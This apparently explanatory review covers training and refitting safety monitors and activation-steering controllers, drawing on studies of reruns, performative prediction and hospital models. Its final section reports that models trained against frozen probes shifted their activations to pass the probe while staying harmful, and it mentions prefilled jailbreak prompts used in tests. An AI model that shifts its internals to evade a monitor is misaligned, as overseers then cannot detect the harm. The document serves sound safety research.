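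In a pilot of 50 tasks in a household simulation, the agent Qwen-3-8B had a failure rate of 89%, with r = 12% and d = 56%. At those values of r and d, intervention helps overall when the failure rate p is above d/(r + d), or 82%. Intervention did help in the full test, raising the success rate by 2.8 percentage points in the best statistically significant setting. These interventions worked through text, so the rates don't carry over to activation edits, but developers could run the same kind of pilot for a controller.

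### Rerunning the model with the edit off

A developer can estimate the effect of a controller's edit by rerunning the language model from the point in the reply where the edit was made. The developer loads the text up to that point, switches the controller off, lets the model finish, and judges whether the reply is harmful. Doing this several times gives an estimate of how likely the reply was to turn harmful without the edit. The developer then does the same with the edit on, and the difference between the two estimates is the edit's estimated effect.

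While generating, models usually keep the attention data from earlier tokens in memory instead of recomputing them. If the controller edited any of those tokens, the stored data reflect the edits. Restarting generation from the text alone removes the effects of those edits, so a developer who wants to isolate the effect of one late edit has to restore the stored data too. The two methods are equivalent for the first edit in a reply.

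An edit can also seem useless because the controller compensates when that edit is skipped. If the developer skips one edit but leaves the controller on, the monitor may flag the next token and the controller may edit there instead. Switching the controller off for a longer stretch avoids this, but the result then measures the combined effect of all the edits skipped in that stretch.

Reruns take a lot of compute if they start from every token. A 200-token reply has an average of about 100 tokens left at each point, so rerunning once from every token generates about 20,000 tokens, as many as 100 new replies. Rerunning once from each of five evenly spaced points generates about 500.

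A single rerun is also a noisy label, because the model samples its tokens at random. If the true chance of harm from a state is 20%, an estimate from ten reruns has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and a hundred reruns reduce it to 4. When fitting a monitor, it is usually better to use the same computation for one rerun from each of many states, because the fit averages over similar states.

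A rerun cannot undo some consequences of the first run, because a user has already read the first reply and an agent may have already sent an email or deleted a file. Developers therefore need simulated users and a sandbox, and their labels will be only as realistic as the simulation. This work has to happen away from users because the unedited continuations may contain text the controller is supposed to prevent.

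A rerun also provides less information than DAgger's expert, who supplies the correct action. It can show that an edit was better than no edit, but not whether a different direction or strength would have been better.

### Comparing labels in an experiment with agents

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) did large-scale reruns with AI agents. They steered the agents by inserting messages into their context, not by editing activations, and their monitor reads uncertainty scores that come mostly from the agent's token probabilities. They recorded 1,864 unsteered runs, then restarted the agent from every step except the last with each of four types of message and let it finish. This produced about 82,000 continuations, or 44 per original run.

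They then fitted monitors that differed only in their training labels. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent Gemma-4-31B completed on AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated apps. Without steering, it completed 69.0%. The offline monitor reviews a finished run and can return to any step, while the online monitor has to decide during the run.

| Training label | Offline | Online |
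|---|---|---|
| Whether the run failed | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Whether steering helped, yes or no | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| Whether the step was correct, judged afterwards | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Value of continuing without intervention | 71.4 | 72.1 |
| Measured gain from steering | 73.4 | 73.6 |

The measured gain, the difference between the outcomes with and without steering, was the best label in both columns. Offline, it improved the completion rate by 4.4 points, while the value of continuing without intervention, which BRT-Align and RE-Control estimate, improved it by 2.4. Online, it led the other labels by only 1.0 to 1.5 points. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across random splits of the data, so the online ranking is uncertain.

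One reason for the difference is that the agent's first error is often not the best place to intervene. In runs that steering could rescue, the first step judged wrong tended to fall in the last third of the run, while steering helped most in the middle. The signals that best predicted failure were also not the best at locating steps where steering would help.

On AppWorld, steering successful runs with a message at a random step lowered their score by an average of up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for a second agent, Qwen3.6-35B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that only a chosen share of successful training runs, between 5% and 30%, would trigger a message. With this limit, agents steered by the monitor outperformed unsteered agents by an average of 7.8 points across twelve combinations of benchmark, agent and mode.

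Li and colleagues also checked how much of the change came from the restart itself, since an agent can finish differently after a restart even without a message. After they subtracted this effect, their monitor was the best method in 10 of the 12 settings, down from 11. Tests of activation edits need the same control.

The study supports rerun labels, but it doesn't test DAgger. Every restart began from an unsteered run, so the training data contain no decisions about whether to steer an agent a second time. This omission may have made little difference, because in live tests with up to five messages, the first message accounted for at least 70% of the best gain for every method that helped. It would matter more for a controller that edits dozens of tokens in one reply.

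### Refitting a value function on guided text

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, tested repeated refitting for guided decoding. In guided decoding, a value function scores partial replies, and software uses the scores to choose among continuations that the model proposes. It leaves the activations alone. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier value functions were inaccurate because they learned only from unguided replies, which is the same mismatch as in RE-Control. Their method, iterative value refinement, has four steps:

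1. The model writes four replies to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores each finished reply, and every partial version of the reply gets the same score as its label.
3. The value function, a small language model with an added output layer, learns to predict these labels.
4. The model writes new replies under the value function's guidance, and the process returns to step 2.

When collecting guided replies, the software multiplies the probability of each candidate by e^(2V), where V is the candidate's value. If one candidate's value is 0.5 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of 2.7. The labels describe guided replies, which is appropriate because the value function has to rank continuations that will themselves be guided. In effect, Liu and colleagues carry out the further rounds of policy iteration that Kong and colleagues left out.

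The table gives the average reward after each round. For these tests, the software extended several candidate replies in blocks and kept those with the highest values.

| | No guidance | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 3.2 | 4.25 | 4.3 | – |
| Dialogue | – | 2.82 | about 3.1 | 3.15 |

In summarisation, refitting on guided text added only 0.05 to the first round's improvement of 1.05. In dialogue, the second round added about 0.3 and the third about 0.05. Some of the second round's gain could come from having more data, but a fifth reply per prompt in the first round helped only slightly, so the source of the data probably matters too. The same reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain a user would notice.

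The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues estimate that the two-round version takes eight times as much computation as two earlier methods that learn only from unguided replies, but half as much as training the language model itself on preferences.

A safety experiment in the same study illustrates why positive examples are needed. Liu and colleagues fitted one value function on replies from a safety-trained Llama-3 model and another on replies from an uncensored version, then used each to guide both models. The prompts were harmful questions disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

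| Safe replies | No guidance | Value function from safety-trained model | Value function from uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model | 92.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored model | 65.3% | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The safety-trained model did slightly better with the value function trained on the uncensored model's replies than with the one trained on its own, even though its own replies more closely matched what the value function would read in use. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's replies were more varied. Those replies presumably also contained many more harmful examples. If developers collected only the replies edited by a successful controller, their data would also be short of harmful examples. But the test had only 200 prompts, and the difference of 1.3 points is too small to rely on.

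An activation controller probably causes a larger distribution shift than guided decoding does, because guidance chooses among continuations the model already assigns high probability, and its value function takes ordinary text as input, not edited activation vectors. Refitting could therefore help a controller more than it helped guided decoding, but the study can't confirm that.

### Fitting edits with earlier edits in place

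*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT methods mentioned earlier, also describes collecting data with the edits on, but across the layers of a network instead of over rounds of generation. Linear-AcT multiplies each number in an activation by one constant and adds another, with the constants chosen to make activations from toxic sentences resemble those from non-toxic ones. Mean-AcT only adds a constant. For both methods, the researchers fit the layers in sequence, with the edits to lower layers already switched on.

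This resembles forward training, which Ross and colleagues describe as a forerunner of DAgger. Forward training fits a separate policy for each step, using the states that the earlier policies produce. Needing a policy for every step makes it impractical for long tasks, but here the steps are layers, and a network has only a few dozen. There is also no labelling problem, because the non-toxic sentences provide the target.

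The table compares fitting the layers in sequence with fitting them all at once on unedited activations. It gives the percentage of outputs that a language model judged toxic after edits to the attention layers. Without edits, the rates were 13.25% for Gemma2-2B and 15.00% for Llama3-8B.

| | All at once | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT | 5.60 | 5.14 |
| Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT | 5.75 | 5.06 |
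| Llama3-8B, Mean-AcT | 6.73 | 5.60 |
| Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT | 6.55 | 6.68 |

Fitting in sequence gave lower rates in three of these four comparisons and in both further comparisons on other layers of Gemma2-2B. However, no difference exceeded the larger of the two standard deviations. Nguyen and colleagues later found larger benefits for Mean-AcT, so the advantage is probably real but depends on the setup.

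Fitting edits in sequence adapts later edits to earlier ones, but it doesn't adjust an early edit for its effects on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with LinEAS, which trains all the edits together. Its loss adds up the differences between edited toxic activations and unedited non-toxic ones at every layer, so the training of each edit accounts for its effects on later layers.

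Fitted on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS cut the share of toxic outputs on Gemma2-2B from 4.00% to 0.73%, while Linear-AcT cut it to 1.60%. The gains were smaller on two Qwen models, and on DeepSeek-7B the two methods performed about equally (2.30% for LinEAS and 2.23% for Linear-AcT). Fitting LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because each method edited the type of layer that suited it best.

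*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) comes closer to a full controller. It adapts the strength of an edit to the input, and developers can train the component that sets this strength jointly with LinEAS edits, so that the strength it sets reflects the edits themselves.

Lin-AcT and LinEAS both learn from a fixed set of sentences, so they cover the shift that edits cause within one forward pass but not the shift that arises when a steered model writes different text and then reads it.

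### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have let a monitor edit a language model's activations, retrained the monitor on the rollouts it steered, and then compared the retrained version with the original monitor. Kirch and colleagues (2025) use similar vocabulary for a different problem. They studied probes trained on text that the monitored model did not write. They call data on-policy when the monitored model wrote it, whether or not anything steered the model, so their work concerns the source of the text, not the effect of edits.

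The nearest direct test is a student project, ETH Robotics Club's *DAgger Steering at the Representation Boundary*, which uses DAgger to train a steering vector for a frozen robot policy. The robot is told to pick up an orange, and the vector should make it pick up a bottle instead. The expert is the same policy told to pick up the bottle, so it can label any state the steered robot reaches. In early results, steering worked convincingly on scenes like those in training, where the objects lay to the left and right. The robot failed in all the first trials on new scenes, where one object was above the other. The project has no monitor that decides when to steer.

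Using a model as its own expert could also work for language models. A copy instructed to behave safely could supply a preferred next token at any point in a steered reply, using one extra forward pass. This would give DAgger an expert that is always available, as it requires, but only to the extent that the instruction makes the model behave as intended.

A direct test would compare three monitors trained on equal numbers of labelled tokens. The first would be trained only on unedited rollouts. The second and third would get half their data from steered rollouts, with the second using labels from the edited replies and the third using labels from reruns with the edit off. Each monitor would then control the model on new prompts, and a judge that had no part in the labelling would score the replies. Comparing the third monitor's scores with the first's would show how much steered data helps,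 and comparing them with the second's would show how much the reruns help.

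## Whether repeated refitting settles

Each refit in the DAgger loop changes which tokens the controller edits, so the next round produces different data and may require another refit. Performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence what they predict, gives conditions under which this process settles.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. The paper writes θ for a classifier's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying that classifier. For a controller, θ would include the probe's weights and threshold, and D(θ) would be the distribution of labelled activations from the rollouts it controls. Repeated refitting means deploying θ, collecting data from D(θ), fitting the best classifier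 to those data, and deploying that one instead.

A stable point is a classifier that best fits the data its deployment produces, so refitting returns the same classifier. A performative optimum is the classifier with the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data it would produce. The two can differ because refitting compares classifiers only on the data that the current one produced.

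### One parameter

Suppose a classifier has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for every case. The loss on an outcome z is ½(z − θ)², and deploying θ produces outcomes with a mean of 1 + aθ. The best fit to any set of outcomes is their mean, so each refit replaces θ with 1 + aθ.

| Refits | a = 0.5 | a = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.88 | −0.49 |
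| 5 | 1.94 | 1.59 |
| Stable point | 2 | 0.45 |

Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by a. With a = 0.5, the distance halves each time. With a = −1.2, a stable point exists, but refitting overshoots it by more each time.

A prediction is self-fulfilling, like the bank's, when a is positive and self-defeating when a is negative. A controller that prevents harm makes self-defeating predictions if developers label its activations by the edited replies, because higher scores lead to more edits and so to fewer harmful replies in the next round's data.

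### The convergence theorem

The general theorem replaces a with three quantities:

- The sensitivity s (Perdomo and colleagues write ε) is how far the data move per unit change in θ. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss can change per unit change in a data point.
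- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as θ changes.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if s is below γ/β, repeated refitting converges to a single stable point from any starting point. In the one-parameter example, s is the absolute value of a, and β and γ are both 1, so the condition holds when a is between −1 and 1.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, give a short version of the proof. It compares what happens after deploying two different classifiers:

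1. If the classifiers are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most s·d apart.
2. The gradient of the average loss, at any fixed θ, therefore differs between the two datasets by at most β·s·d.
3. At the best fit to the second dataset, the gradient on the second dataset is zero, so the gradient on the first is at most β·s·d.
4. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum. The two best fits are therefore at most (sβ/γ)·d apart.

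If sβ/γ is below 1, every refit brings the two classifiers closer together. Refitting is then a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated refits converge to a single fixed point. When sβ/γ is 0.5, ten refits reduce the distance to that point by a factor of 1,000. When it is 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 refits.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that each assumption is necessary for a general guarantee. For example, if the loss is linear in θ, refitting can jump between −1 and 1 forever, however small s is. Without curvature, even a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of the range to the other. A particular system may still settle when the condition fails.

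The theorem assumes unlimited data in each round. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) calculates what happens with a fixed number of fresh cases per round. In the one-parameter example with a = 0.5, outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 cases per round, θ never settles and is typically about 0.12 from the stable point. It does settle if the samples grow slowly from round to round, or if refitting includes a penalty on moving away from the previous classifier and the penalty's weight increases with each round.

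### A stable point need not be the best

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In one version of their example, the classifier predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.25θ. (In the original there is a second coin with the opposite bias, which doesn't affect the result.)

Refitting settles at θ = 0.27, where the prediction and the true probability are both 77%. The average squared error is 0.179. But at θ = 0.4 the error is only 0.170, although the classifier now predicts 90% and the coin lands heads 80% of the time. The more extreme prediction is less accurate as a probability, but it makes the coin less random and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the current data better, from "steering", which means moving the data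 somewhere easier to predict. (Their term has nothing to do with editing activations.)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points and optima are at most 2Ls/γ apart, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data, so they are close together when the classifier has little influence. When it has more influence, refitting can do harm. Kabra and Patel show that the stable point is optimal in problems like the one-parameter example, where θ shifts only the mean of the data, but not when θ also affects their spread. Suppose that a is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1 + 0.25θ.

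| Refits | θ | Average loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.04 |
| Limit | 2 | 1.13 |

The lowest possible loss is 0.90, at θ = 0.8. The first refit comes close to it, but later refits move away, and the stable point has a higher loss than never refitting. Kabra and Patel correct this by adding a penalty of ½λθ². In this example, refitting settles at 0.8 only if λ = 0.75. They acknowledge that calculating λ requires knowing how the data change with θ. The last step of the DAgger loop would find the first refit without that knowledge, because it compares the monitors from all rounds, each on rollouts it has controlled.

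*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why optimality is harder to confirm than stability. Checking that a classifier is stable requires only data from its own deployment, while checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every other classifier would perform on the data its deployment would produce. Developers of activation controllers are better placed to make this comparison than a bank, since they can run their own model under many candidate monitors before releasing any of them.

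### The sensitivity of a controller

None of these studies deals with activations, so applying the theorem to a controller requires some inference. The easiest part to calculate is how changing the threshold directly affects the activations at the edited layer.

With activation capping, a refit that raises the threshold τ by a small amount raises every capped activation by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. Counting only this effect, s equals the share of tokens that the controller caps, which is at most 1.

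When a controller instead adds a fixed vector, raising its threshold leaves most activations unchanged, but tokens with scores just above the old threshold lose their whole edit. The sensitivity, s, is the length of the edit times the density of scores at the threshold. If 10% of tokens have scores within one unit above the threshold, spread evenly, and the edit is 6 units long, s is about 0.6. If refitting also changes the direction of the edits, as it would in BRT-Align, every edited activation moves and s is higher.

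The full sensitivity is probably even higher, because a small threshold change that removes one early edit can alter every later activation in the reply.

The theorem guarantees that refitting settles only if s is below γ/β, which is low for ordinary probes. The logistic regression loss is almost flat in places, so only the penalty on large weights guarantees any curvature. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² and λ = 0.01, γ is 0.01. Since β is about 1 or more, s would have to be below roughly 0.01, and a controller that adds a 6-unit vector would exceed that many times over. Refitting might still settle in practice, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

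The only related measurements come from the guided decoding experiments of Liu and colleagues. In dialogue, the third round of refitting raised the reward by much less than the second. A contraction would produce shrinking gains, but two gains in one reward score are weak evidence, and guided decoding doesn't edit activations.

### Hard thresholds

A finite s means a small change in θ produces a correspondingly small change in the data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that decisions based on a cut-off can violate this. For example, public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off. For a controller with a fixed edit, the assumption fails when many tokens have the same score, because a tiny change in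 the threshold can switch all their edits on or off at once.

In the earlier example with 1,000 replies, the monitor flagged 135, of which 67% would turn harmful without edits and 7% with them. Suppose the monitor can't tell these replies apart, so it gives them all the same estimated chance of harm, and the controller edits them if that estimate is above 50%. Refitting on the edited replies lowers the estimate to 7%, and the controller stops editing, as in the original example. Refitting on the unedited replies then raises the estimate to 67%, and the controller starts editing again. No estimate is stable, because any estimate above 50% leads to a harm rate of 7% and any estimate below 50% leads to a rate of 67%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which refitting alternates between 0 and 1.

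The controller could instead edit with a probability that rises gradually with the score, as CLABS does. The table compares this with other options for the same 135 replies. The figures are calculated from the example and are not experimental results.

| Method | Estimated chance of harm | Share edited | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold, refit on the latest round | Alternates between 67% and 7% | All, then none | 7%, then 67% |
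| Hard threshold, refit on all rounds so far | Settles near 50% | 28% on average | 50% on average |
| Probability of an edit equals the estimate | Settles at 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Hard threshold, labels from reruns without edits | 67% | All | 7% |

Editing gradually makes the estimate settle at 42%, which is correct because 42% of the replies are harmful. But the controller could have reduced the harmful share to 7% by editing every reply. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in medicine. A patient has a 50% risk if untreated and 10% if treated, and doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk. A stable score might be 30%, which leads to mild treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%.

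Checking a stable monitor against its own deployment data won't reveal this problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable classifier never contradict it. Even the performative optimum might not help. It minimises prediction error, and a monitor can predict harm accurately without preventing it.

### Pooled data and penalties

A general result covers the second method in the table, refitting on all the data so far. Farina and Perdomo prove that if developers refit with any no-regret algorithm, a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds is approximately stable, meaning that no single classifier would have done much better on the data that results from using the mixture. The approximation improves with more rounds. The proof makes no assumption about how the data respond to the classifier, so the result holds even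 for hard thresholds.

DAgger's guarantee relies on the same no-regret property, and DAgger also keeps the data from earlier rounds. The result depends on randomising because a single stable classifier may not exist. Farina and Perdomo note that even if one exists, it can be extremely hard to compute when sβ/γ is above 1.

But the result guarantees only stability. In the example, the mixture leaves 72% of the flagged replies unedited, and half of them are harmful. Farina and Perdomo warn that in the worst cases stable solutions have the highest possible loss, and they do not establish what would rule this out.

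Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, looks at what refitting converges to when a classifier's influence is strong. He assumes that the average outcome for an input x is

m(x) + a·f(x)

where f(x) is the current prediction, a is the strength of the feedback, and m(x) is a part of the outcome that the classifier can't influence, which he calls the stable signal. In his example of predicting how long people watch a video, m(x) reflects the video's quality, and a is positive because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. With squared loss and a penalty λ on large predictions, each refit gives

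new f(x) = [m(x) + a·f(x)] / (1 + λ)

Refitting with the penalty converges whenever a is between −(1 + λ) and 1 + λ, so a large enough λ makes it converge however strong the feedback is. In the one-parameter example, where m = 1, refitting with a = −1.2 diverges without a penalty. A penalty of λ = 0.5 changes the multiplier to −0.8, so θ converges. The penalty also moves the stable point from 0.45 to 0.37.

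Developers could also calculate the original stable point from just two refits. In the example, θ goes from 0 to 1 to −0.2, so it changes by 1 and then by −1.2. Dividing the second change by the first gives a = −1.2, and the stable point is 1/(1 + 1.2) = 0.45, even though refitting would never reach it. The calculation is exact only if the response is linear and the data are unlimited, but developers could use the ratio as a rough test of whether their own refits are likely to settle.

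If a is the same for every input, the penalised predictions settle at a fixed multiple of the stable signal m(x). As long as a is below 1 + λ, they rank inputs in the same order as m(x), though the threshold needs adjusting. For a monitor, m(x) might be the harmfulness of a request, which edits can't change.

However, a controller that edits only some inputs creates more feedback for those inputs. Suppose the stable signal is 0.8 for one request and 0.5 for another, and edits create feedback of −0.8 on the first and none on the second. Without a penalty, the first prediction settles at 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44 and the second at 0.5. The monitor is stable but ranks the more harmful request as safer. Hardt's analysis covers feedback that varies between inputs, but applying it to a controller is again an inference.

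### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals use models that predict which patients will deteriorate so that doctors can treat them early. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in 2019 that the better such a model and the treatments it prompts work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting may not be the best response. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of flu vaccination. If a high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rare, and a model refitted on the new data may make vaccination look unnecessary.

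Liley and colleagues prove that under repeated refitting, predictions either converge to values that account for their own effect or end up alternating between two values. They also show that a more accurate fitting procedure can worsen performance once the model guides treatment.

The best estimate of the size of the effect comes from a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023). Using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospital systems in New York and Boston, they varied how often doctors acted on a model's predictions of death and how well the treatments worked. They set the model's threshold so that it caught 90% of deaths, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged.

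| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Refit a mortality model once after use | Lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Fit a mortality model after a kidney injury model had been in use | Lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Use both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), models trained on the new data did worse than the original in every scenario. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and concluded that hospitals may need to record when a model has influenced care. The study simulated treatment effects on real patient data, so its figures show what could happen under plausible assumptions rather than what has happened in hospitals. They also cover only one refit, so they don't show whether the losses would grow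 or level off.

The results for two models matter for developers who run several controllers on one language model, because each controller changes the activations that the others read. For this case, Farina and Perdomo cite an earlier result that refitting converges if the squares of the individual values of sβ/γ add up to less than 1. Four monitors with a value of 0.6 each would individually meet the original condition, but together they would fail this one because their squares add up to 1.44.

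Predictions can also make themselves come true. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts 9% for one group of transplant patients, so they don't get ECMO, and more of them die. After a refit, the model predicts 0% for this group, and the data will keep matching that prediction. The same could happen with a controller if its edits made replies incoherent and incoherent replies were labeled as failures. The monitor would appear more accurate with each refit because the edits were causing the failures it predicted.

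### Keeping some cases untouched

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose refitting the score only on a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom doctors don't see a score. Patients who had a score but received no treatment can't serve as the holdout set, because they aren't a random sample. Patients in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, so the set shouldn't be larger than necessary. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen holdout size, the total cost grows with the number of patients N as N^(2/3), so eight times as many patients would mean only four times the total cost. If hospitals never update the score, or refit it on treated patients, the total cost grows in proportion to N.

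For a controller, the equivalent is to refit on rollouts with all edits switched off. These data don't depend on the monitor, so s is zero and refitting settles after one round. But they are also the off-policy data that caused the original mismatch.

If rollouts restart from steered states with the controller off, as described earlier, the labels no longer depend on whether the controller went on to edit the reply, which removes the alternation in the example. But the choice of monitor still affects which states the rollouts reach, so s isn't zero and refitting could still fail to settle. Developers can test for this by running several rounds of refitting and checking whether the monitor's parameters change less each time. They would also need to measure how many of the controlled replies are harmful, because a monitor can settle while that number stays high.

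## When the monitor's score trains the model

Besides refitting the monitor, developers can use its score to train the model. Each training step changes the model's weights, so the model computes different activations for the probe even from the same text. This loop is slower than a controller's because the model changes between training steps instead of between tokens.

Training can lower a probe's average score by making harmful replies rarer, or by changing the model's activations so that the probe scores the same replies lower. Suppose a model answers a certain request with a harmful reply 60% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time, and the probe scores these replies at 2 and −1. The average score is 0.8. If training reduces the harmful reply to 10%, the average falls to −0.7. If the model instead writes the harmful reply just as often, but its activations change so that the probe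 scores that reply at −2, the average falls further, to −1.6.

### A loss made from probe scores

Libon and colleagues tested this kind of training in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. For harmfulness, they started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism, and an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Abliteration stops a model from refusing by removing the directions in its activations that produce refusals.

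They fitted the first probe on 1,500 replies from BeaverTails, half of them harmful, using activations from layer 19. Every token got the label of its reply, and a score z above zero counted as harmful. Each of the 50 training steps then went as follows:

1. The current model writes replies to eight harmful and eight benign prompts.
2. The probe scores the activation at every token of these replies.
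3. The training software adjusts a set of LoRA weights to reduce the loss.
4. The researchers update the probe or leave it alone, depending on the experiment.

With a single probe, the loss is

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL

A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum that is averaged, a token at −0.4 adds 0.6, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. Training therefore pushes every token to the benign side by a margin of 1, but no further. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on ordinary, benign exchanges. It protects the model's general abilities but doesn't directly limit how the model answers harmful prompts. Its weight β was 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.

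Libon and colleagues also tried a set of 16 probes on nonlinear features, adapted from the safety polytope of Chen and colleagues. This detector flags a token if any probe does, and the loss adds up the 16 probes' terms.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

The researchers mainly compared three ways of handling the probe during training. A frozen probe never changes. A continuously updated probe keeps its weights after each change to the model and trains further on the model's new activations. In the retrained regime, the researchers discard the probe after each change and fit a new one from scratch.

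With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models stayed harmful. Their StrongREJECT scores on 100 test prompts never fell below 0.40. StrongREJECT uses a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how much usable help a reply gives to a harmful request. The table shows StrongREJECT scores on 40 other harmful prompts. In the "prefilled" columns, an attacker has written the start of the model's reply, which promises step-by-step instructions.

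| Training | Mistral | Mistral, prefilled | Llama | Llama, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

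Updating or retraining the probe made a large difference in every case, but neither was consistently better. For comparison, the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09 on direct requests and 0.59 with a prefilled opening.

These results come from the best checkpoint of each run. Libon and colleagues considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the model's scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and picked the one with the lowest StrongREJECT score on the first 100 prompts. They used the probe for the training signal, but chose the stopping point using a judge that reads the model's output.

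On Mistral, probe training also gave a better balance of safety and ability than steering with a fixed vector or with Chen and colleagues' polytope. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Probe training beat DPO when there were few pairs, and the two were about equal with 5,000.

In their honesty experiment, Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers. The probes read layers 20 to 35 and were trained on replies given under instructions to lie or be honest. The MASK benchmark measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. The share of honest answers on 100 MASK prompts rose from 47% to 63% with an updated linear probe, 70% with the nonlinear polytope and 75% with a linear polytope. The researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose which checkpoint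 to report, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The honesty results cover only continuously updated probes, so they don't show whether a frozen probe would have failed there too.

### How the activations moved

The frozen linear probe failed because the activations moved across its boundary. Its average score fell for both harmful and benign replies, until even the harmful average was below zero, on the benign side. The two groups were still separable. This resembles the earlier example in which every score dropped by 3 and a fixed threshold caught nothing.

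The updated and retrained probes turned to follow the activations, ending at angles of up to about 90 degrees to the original probe.

Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the trained models to check whether harmfulness was still detectable. On the models trained with updated probes, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two untrained models. For dishonesty, the figures were 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.99. These results are encouraging for later audits, but they are weak evidence of how the models behave, because new probes did just as well on the models trained against frozen probes, which were still harmful.

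*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the harmfulness experiment, and the original probe did much worse this time. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 training steps, whether the probe used in training was frozen or refitted. Training must therefore have changed the ranking of the scores as well as their overall level. A new linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. These figures come from one training run per setting.

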